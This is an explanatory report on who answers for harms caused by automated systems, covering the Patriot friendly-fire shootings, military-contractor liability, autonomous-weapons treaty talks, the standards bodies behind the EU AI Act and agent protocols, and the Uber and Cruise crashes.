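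### The Patriot killings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US batteries of Patriot, a largely automatic ground-based air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's computer tracks objects in the air and classifies them by how they fly and whether they answer an electronic request to identify themselves. In semi-automatic mode a person must order each launch, while in automatic mode the computer can launch unless someone stops it.

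On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

A British military board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery was working without its usual communications links, so its crew had less information about nearby aircraft. The board also blamed the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. It said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Its other criticisms included the rules of engagement and training that hadn't prepared crews to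 spot false alarms.

A person made the final decision to fire at the Tornado, but the people who wrote the criteria had already determined what the crew's screen would show. It showed an incoming missile, which the crew's rules permitted them to shoot down.

The automatic mode played a larger part in the death of Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, on 2 April. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The computer reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, which was supposed to keep a person in control because the battery couldn't fire until someone made them ready. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire, but had overlooked the automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the battery fired two missiles by itself, and they hit White's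 F/A-18.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also pointed out that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, given about 60 batteries and 41,000 allied flights. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two wrong classifications on average. A pre-release test of a few thousand flights would almost certainly have missed an error that rare.

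No prosecution followed either shooting, and neither government publicly held anyone to account for the classification criteria. The British board's job was to explain the accident, not to assign blame, and its published findings don't identify who wrote the criteria. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, because the crew were easy to identify but had mostly followed their rules, while the people who wrote those rules stayed anonymous.

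The 2023 directive might not have changed much. A supervised system that protects a base from missiles fits the exemption for local defence, so a new weapon like Patriot would probably not need senior approval. The exemption depends on the targets the military intends to attack, and nobody intended Patriot to attack a Tornado.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

Commanders are the easiest people to hold responsible because they decide to use the weapon. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who sent the invented drone to the edge of the town, knowing it would probably hit five civilian vehicles for every two tanks, might be guilty. But if the commander had seen only the results of desert tests, a prosecutor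 would struggle to prove the commander knew this.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Additional Protocol I, it may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules, even if no particular soldier is proven guilty. But a reasonable mistake may not break the rules, and foreign victims usually can't sue a state in their own courts because states have immunity there. In 2016, legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Her proposal would compensate victims, but someone inside the state would still have to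 find out who chose the criteria.

#### Developers and war crimes

Some developers of autonomous weapons can be criminally liable, although the philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a fully autonomous weapon's war crime. An engineer who deliberately trained a drone to attack ambulances, knowing that an army would use it that way, could be guilty of a war crime. Prosecutors would find it much harder to convict an engineer who carelessly accepted a 1% error rate, because the Rome Statute normally requires a person to intend the harm or to know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only of a risk, such as that a commander might one day use the drone near a town, is usually not enough.

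It is also hard to charge the engineer with assisting someone else's crime. Under the Rome Statute, the helper must act for the purpose of making the crime easier, but most engineers want their weapon to hit the right targets. Some earlier international courts required only that the helper knew about the crime.

Timing is a further problem, which Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack examined in 2014. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but developers may finish their work years before the conflict begins. An engineer who updates the software during a war is much more closely connected to what the weapon does.

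Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher ran a firm that supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. In 1946, prosecutors had strong evidence against them, and a British military court convicted them of supplying the gas knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's technician, after its legal adviser pointed out that there was no evidence he could have influenced or stopped the supply. An engineer who implements someone else's target criteria could make a similar defence, but the person with authority to approve those criteria could not.

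### Why victims may be unable to sue in the United States

Victims could instead sue for compensation in a civil court, which doesn't require proof of a crime. This is difficult in the United States because the law protects the government that approves a weapon and often the company that builds it.

The company's main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 1988. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court set out three conditions under which a military supplier is not liable for a design defect:

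1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court then sent the case back for the appeals court to check whether it had applied the right test.

The majority reasoned that the government already has immunity for policy choices such as trading some safety for better combat performance. If suppliers were liable for harm from those choices, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The warning condition removes a supplier's incentive to keep quiet about a danger. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that Congress had considered protecting contractors and had not done so.

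The defence covers only choices that the government actually made. The Court gave the example of an official who orders a standard helicopter by model number without considering the hatch. The defence would not protect the maker in that case. Suppose the government approved the invented drone's 1% error rate, and the drone then mistook a bus for a tank. The builder could cite the specification, but the defence would be weaker if the error came from the builder's own decision to train the software without pictures of buses. A learned classifier therefore makes the first condition harder to apply, because the government may specify how often the software must be right without specifying how it recognises a tank. The defence would fail if the builder knew about the problem and didn't tell the government.

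In July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that supplied the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed both sets of claims. US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat in time of war, and the court held that this included undeclared hostilities. It extended the protection to the companies, reasoning that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to people it attacks in combat, even by mistake, and that a claim against a supplier would impose that duty indirectly.

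A lower court in California used similar reasoning in 1993 to dismiss a claim by the families of US Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War. The families alleged a manufacturing fault, which the *Boyle* defence doesn't cover because a faulty missile would not have matched its specifications. Courts have disagreed about how far the combat rule protects a contractor that departs from its instructions, so a builder can't assume the rule will protect it in every case.

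The families of the Patriot victims would have met most of these obstacles. White's family couldn't have sued the government because, since 1950, the Supreme Court has barred claims for injuries that arise from military service. The combat rule and a separate bar on claims arising in foreign countries would have blocked the British families' claims against the government. The manufacturer could have relied on *Koohi*, and also on *Boyle* if the government had approved the classification criteria. The government keeps its own immunity, and the more precisely it specifies such criteria, the stronger the manufacturer's defence becomes. A precise specification, which is the best evidence of who wrote the criteria, can therefore also defeat the victim's claim.

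Governments sometimes pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian passengers. But no court examined whether the air defence system or the way it displayed information had contributed to the mistake.

### The UN talks of November 2026

An international treaty could give national reviewers more specific rules to apply. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. These conditions determined how many civilian vehicles the drone in the invented example attacked.

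States discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The conference acts by consensus, so a few states can block a decision, and it ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes it to Russia alone. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

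The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for one. Under the resulting compromise, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

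Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it. Unless the protocol required them to publish their reviews, each government could still decide in private whether its weapons complied.

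## What do standards bodies decide, and can they be held to account?

Civilian manufacturers also follow rules that others wrote in closed meetings. Many of these rules are technical standards, in which a committee agrees on terms, test methods or requirements. Most standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer may struggle to sell its product without following them. The committees usually leave the manufacturer to make the hardest choices about which actions to permit. People hurt by a bad standard can rarely hold the committee to account.

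### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Legislators and regulators can write a standard into the law. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars borrowed the levels of automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE that also defines the term "operational design domain". To get a permit to deploy such a car, a manufacturer had to state the car's operational design domain and certify that the car couldn't drive itself outside that domain.

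Buyers and insurers can have the same effect without any law. A supermarket chain might refuse to buy the delivery robot unless the manufacturer promises in the contract to follow a particular standard, and a city might ask bidders for the same promise. Insurers can charge more for a product that doesn't follow one, or refuse to cover it. Fire insurers funded the early work of UL, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 and now has a safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

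After an accident, a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonably careful manufacturer would have done. Following the standard helps the manufacturer's defence but usually doesn't guarantee success. Departing from it is riskier, because the manufacturer will have to explain why it chose a different approach.

### What the vehicle standards leave open

SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where a car can drive itself anywhere a human driver could. A Level 4 car drives without human help, but only in the conditions its manufacturer chooses, called its operational design domain. A car limited to one quiet street in dry weather can therefore have the same level as a robotaxi that covers a whole city. Under the standard, a Level 4 car that can't continue should also reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. The manufacturer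 decides whether that means stopping at once or finding somewhere safer to stop, a choice that mattered when the delivery robot stopped halfway across a road.

In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a fuller vocabulary for these domains, ISO 34503. It sorts the conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An earlier British specification, PAS 1883, defines some of the terms numerically. Heavy rain, for example, means 7.6 to 50 millimetres an hour. If the robot's list bans heavy rain, anyone with a rain gauge can check whether the robot complied. But the manufacturer can't learn from the definition whether the robot's camera would still detect a motorcycle at 7.5 millimetres an hour.

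*Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024) reports that the British Standards Institution, which published that specification, wants users to understand what an automated vehicle can and can't do, which it calls "informed safety". This would help the shop worker who sends the robot out more than the pedestrian who meets it.

Another standard, ASAM OpenODD, puts the description into a form that software can read. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, explain that it offers two kinds of definition. A restrictive definition works like a list of what is allowed, and a permissive one like a list of what is forbidden. OpenODD leaves the choice to whoever writes the description, who can use one kind throughout or choose separately for each attribute. A restrictive definition would keep the robot off the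 flooded pavement, as long as it could detect the water, and a permissive one would let it drive in.

UL 4600, first released in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. It lists many topics that the manufacturer must address and requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. But it doesn't set a pass mark for safety or an acceptable level of risk, so the robot's assessor couldn't learn from it whether 3,000 test approaches are enough.

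| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | The meaning of each level of automation | The level to aim for and the operating conditions |
| ISO 34503 | The attributes that describe operating conditions | The permitted values, such as the heaviest rain |
| ASAM OpenODD | A format that software can read | Whether to permit conditions that the description leaves out |
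| UL 4600 | The topics a safety case must cover, and the need for independent assessment | The acceptable level of risk |

These documents apply mainly to road vehicles. A pavement robot's manufacturer could borrow from them all, but none specifies a distance, so it could still set its own rule, such as "no vehicle within 50 metres". Using the documents would make that choice easier to examine, because the manufacturer would have to describe its conditions in standard terms and defend them to an assessor.

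### Who writes standards and who pays

Most committee members are volunteers from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. At SAE they take part as individuals, although their employers often pay for their time. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the working groups and have one vote each. Standards bodies earn money by selling the finished texts and sometimes the drafts. For example, the German body DIN (2026) sells a draft standard on AI quality management from €149.80.

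ISO defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A standard passes the final vote if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that develop US national standards. For safety standards, its rules normally stop any one interest group, such as manufacturers, from holding more than a third of the seats on the voting body.

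These rules protect only the people who take part in meetings. A charity for wheelchair users could oppose a minimum pavement width that suits robot manufacturers, but it would have to pay someone to attend for several years. If it can't, the standards body treats it as having no objection.

Appeals have similar limits. At ISO, only a national body can appeal, first to the committee above the one that made the decision and eventually to ISO's governing council. ANSI's system is more open, because anyone whose interests a standard directly and materially affects can appeal. But ANSI's appeal panels consider whether the committee followed fair procedures, not whether a technical requirement, such as a distance of 50 metres, is right.

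### How the EU's AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts extra requirements on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and some police investigations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, to turn these requirements into technical standards. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, record keeping and accuracy, according to the Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*.

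A finished standard gains legal force when the Commission approves it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, the authorities then have to prove that the system doesn't comply. A developer can ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance in some other way.

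CEN and CENELEC were so late that the EU changed the law. The main dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026:

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission extends it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC miss it again |
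| July 2026 | The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission publishes the reference of the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |

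The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the late standards as one reason the Act had become more burdensome than legislators expected. A private committee's delay therefore helped postpone the law, although national governments were also late in setting up their authorities.

A post on the blog adamleonsmith offers two explanations for the delay. The committee is one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, so agreement takes a long time. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with no established practice, so the committee had to work out what engineers should do, which is harder than writing down what careful engineers already do.

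In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought this could undermine consensus. A year later only EN 18286 had legal force, so the change in procedure had not ended the delays.

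EN 18286 covers the developer's quality management system, which is how it organises decisions, documents and checks throughout an AI system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "a concrete framework for governance". If the delivery robot counted as high-risk, the standard could help the city safety board find out how the manufacturer approved the robot's 50-metre limit. But a company with a good quality management system can still approve a bad limit. The standards on risk management and accuracy, which relate more closely to what is on the list, are unfinished.

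#### Who takes part in the AI committee

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that large technology companies dominated the committee. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

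Both figures have weaknesses. The campaign group had to work out who employed each member, because the committee's online list shows only which national body appointed them. The Commission's figure comes from a voluntary questionnaire, and its "independent" experts could include consultants whose clients are AI companies. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

Head counts also don't measure influence. The Commission's reply describes four organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of wider interests:

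- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in every working group. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.
- The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on making the committee more inclusive.
- Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management.
- ECOS, for environmental groups, seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

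The EU gives these four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to boilers. It has also paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts through a programme for digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average. These sums can pay for people to take part, but a large AI company can pay several engineers to work on standards full-time. Only the national bodies can vote on the final draft.

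#### Do private committees make political choices?

Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the AI Act's real rule-making would happen in standards committees. The Act's wording supports their argument, because it requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" and its accuracy to be "appropriate", and somebody has to decide what those words mean.

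If a committee declares that a pedestrian detector may miss one person in 1,000, it decides how much danger the public should accept. If it instead tells each developer to choose a suitable rate and write down the reasons, the developer makes that decision and can still claim the presumption of conformity. No elected body chooses the rate in either case.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the arrangement by saying that legislators set the essential requirements and committees supply technical detail that officials can't write alone. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules on conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that such rules would exclude engineers who work for AI developers, and that the committee needs their knowledge.

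This argument is good for deciding how to test a camera in the rain, but weaker for deciding how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, because engineers know no more about that than other people do. The Commission has recognised that technical language can hide such choices. It refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for the Act's quality management rules, partly because "risk" in the standard largely means risk to an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

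CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without voting or drafting. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Once a standard is finished, the Commission can refuse to publish its reference. If the Commission does publish it, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference.

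In Bovens's terms, CEN and CENELEC have a forum that can question them and impose consequences. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements. If the law requires only that something be "appropriate", a wide range of content will meet that requirement.

### What the EU's highest court has decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made these private texts more public. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder used crushed stone under the floors of a new youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what the harmonised standard for such stone meant and what effect it had.

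The Court agreed to interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law. A private organisation had written it, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is therefore in a strong position with a regulator but can still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

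The judgment made the Commission accountable for more. It has since issued new guidance to its officials on checking standards, and it says it keeps improving its reviews to avoid legal challenges. More careful checking should catch more mistakes, but it can also delay standards.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused because the texts were under copyright. The Court ruled that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. The Commission says it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, which should now include EN 18286.

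The drafting is still mostly secret. CEN and CENELEC tell participants to keep working documents within the organisations, and not to reveal who said what or whom the speakers work for. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission says that drafts and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards organisations' business.

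Anjinho closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration and concluding that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards organisations to be more open. The rules may also change. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards.

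For now, someone harmed by a system that followed EN 18286 can ask to read the standard, but probably can't find out who proposed a particular clause or who objected to it. This is another case of Bovens's problem of many hands, except that here confidentiality rules help cause it.

### When US courts make standards bodies pay

In the United States, injured people have sometimes sued the standards body itself. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, when the American Association of Blood Banks didn't require its members to use an indirect test that might have screened out the infected blood. A jury held the association 30% responsible, which came to $405,000, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, the court stressed that the association inspected and accredited blood banks, and that it had invited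 hospitals, patients and the government to rely on its standards.

Three years later, in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks*, a California appeals court reached the opposite result about the same association and period. A child had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The court held that the association owed the child no duty of care, partly because scientists at the time disagreed about how serious the danger was and whether the indirect test was worthwhile. It also worried that liability would discourage organisations from setting standards.

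The National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, has also both won and lost lawsuits over its standards. In 1987 a New Jersey trial court dismissed an injured diver's claim in *Meyers v. Donnatacci*, because the institute's standards were voluntary and it couldn't control what its members built. But in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a Washington appeals court upheld a verdict against it. Shawn Meneely, a teenager, was paralysed when he dived into a pool from a board that the institute's standard allowed for that type of pool. The institute had learned from studies that some divers were at risk in such pools, but it neither changed the standard nor warned anyone. The board's manufacturer had relied on the standard, and the jury held the institute responsible for $6.6 million of an $11 million award.

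Other courts have found no duty where the body only published technical information. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), a man died when a truck tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a rim of the wrong size. A New York court dismissed the claim against the association that published tyre and rim dimensions, because the association didn't control the manufacturers.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) was an antitrust case brought by a competitor, not an injured person. Hydrolevel made a safety device that cut off the fuel when a boiler ran low on water. An executive of a rival manufacturer, who was vice-chairman of the society's relevant committee, helped draft a letter asking whether the society's code allowed devices like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman prepared a reply suggesting that they were unsafe, and the rival's sales staff showed it to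 customers. The two men were volunteers, and the society hadn't approved the scheme. The US Supreme Court still held the society liable, by six votes to three, because the men had used its authority and it was in the best position to prevent that.

Reliance best explains the injury cases. A standards body is most likely to owe a duty if other people reasonably let it make the safety decision for them, especially if it checks that they follow the standard or learns that the standard is dangerous. The Californian decision doesn't fully fit this explanation, because hospitals relied on the blood banks' association there too. Courts in different states also give different weight to the concern that liability would discourage standards, so no standards body can be sure of the result.

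A pedestrian hit by the delivery robot would have a weak claim against SAE or ISO. Their standards supply terms for describing a crossing, so the manufacturer couldn't have relied on them for the 50-metre limit. A trade association would be much closer to the pool institute's position if it recommended 50 metres, certified robots that used that limit and then ignored reports of collisions with motorcycles. US law may therefore discourage standards bodies from setting the specific numbers that would be most useful to the people who write the lists.

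### New standards for software agents

Software agents need a common way to connect to tools. The most prominent standard for this is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. It lets an agent list the tools a server offers, such as "search email" or "delete file", and request to use them.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it with support from Google, Microsoft and others, and it later announced 97 more members. Its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but not what goes into the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced that its existing maintainers, the programmers who look after the specification, would keep control of its technical direction. According to mcp.directory's *MCP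 Foundation 2026*, they are organised in ranks, with lead maintainers at the top.

Anyone can go online to read proposals for changing the protocol and see who wrote them. It is harder to trace who wrote a JTC 21 draft. But no public authority has to approve changes to the protocol, and no one representing the people whose email an agent might delete is guaranteed a role.

The protocol only partly covers permissions. Under the November 2025 specification, a server can require authorisation and limit an agent to certain kinds of access, such as reading files without changing them. Whoever runs the server chooses the limits. Developers are also supposed to get the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce this. A tool can carry a label stating that it only reads data or that it may destroy data. The tool's author writes the label,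 so under the specification developers shouldn't rely on it unless they trust the server.

NIST publishes voluntary guidance and doesn't regulate companies. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols for AI agents, as well as research into how to secure and identify them. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. Such work could make it easier to prove which agent acted, for whom and with what permission, but it would not list the actions an agent should be allowed to take. One of the centre's questions was how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

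## What happened in civilian accidents that turned on a built-in choice?

Accident investigators can sometimes trace an injury to a choice that standards and regulators had left to the manufacturer. Three well-documented cases involve an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi and Boeing's 737 MAX. In each, software followed a rule that someone at the company had chosen, and the rule caused harm or made it worse.

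### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

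Uber worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist. It may have had some reason to, since other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB doesn't say that sudden braking was the cause. Uber therefore restricted what the car could do in an emergency, defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared) or increasing the braking very rapidly. When one occurred, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it could brake at up to 0.71 g, but only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

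Two other choices made the software slower to detect an emergency. It didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing it. It also discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph (71 km/h) | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
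| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicts a collision, and the one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The hold ends, the alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
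| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez starts to steer left |

Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and another of Uber's limits let the braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, or at about 23 mph with the faster increase that Uber adopted after the crash. Both speeds are rough calculations that ignore any lag in the brakes. A reviewer who looked at each limit separately could easily have missed their combined effect.

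The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre that repeated the scenario with a dummy also found that the standard car avoided the collision or slowed down a lot. Uber fixed the radar and braking conflicts before it resumed road tests nine months after the crash.

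Nobody outside Uber had to approve any of these choices. Arizona didn't require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked only for voluntary safety reports, which didn't need its approval. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

The division relied on the operator instead, and in autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators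 but seldom checked the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB can question a company and publish a judgement, but what Bovens calls consequences must come from someone else. It can't punish anyone, and federal law bars claimants from using its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

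Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She then returned the case to the local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program, and blamed Uber for removing the second employee. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. No one was charged over the braking rules, and the people who wrote them remained anonymous, as did those who wrote the Patriot system's classification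 criteria.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

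The most detailed accounts come from two firms that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the first impact. It would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, about when the woman landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds beforehand and hit her at 18.6 mph. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that the collision would put her in the car's lane. Earlier braking could have reduced her injuries.

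Cruise had written the rule that determined what the car did next. After some collisions, the car made an emergency stop. After others that it rated as less severe, including this apparent side impact, it moved to the outermost lane and stopped, away from traffic. The SAE standard leaves that choice to the manufacturer. Clearing the lane can prevent another crash, but a person the car has just hit may be underneath it.

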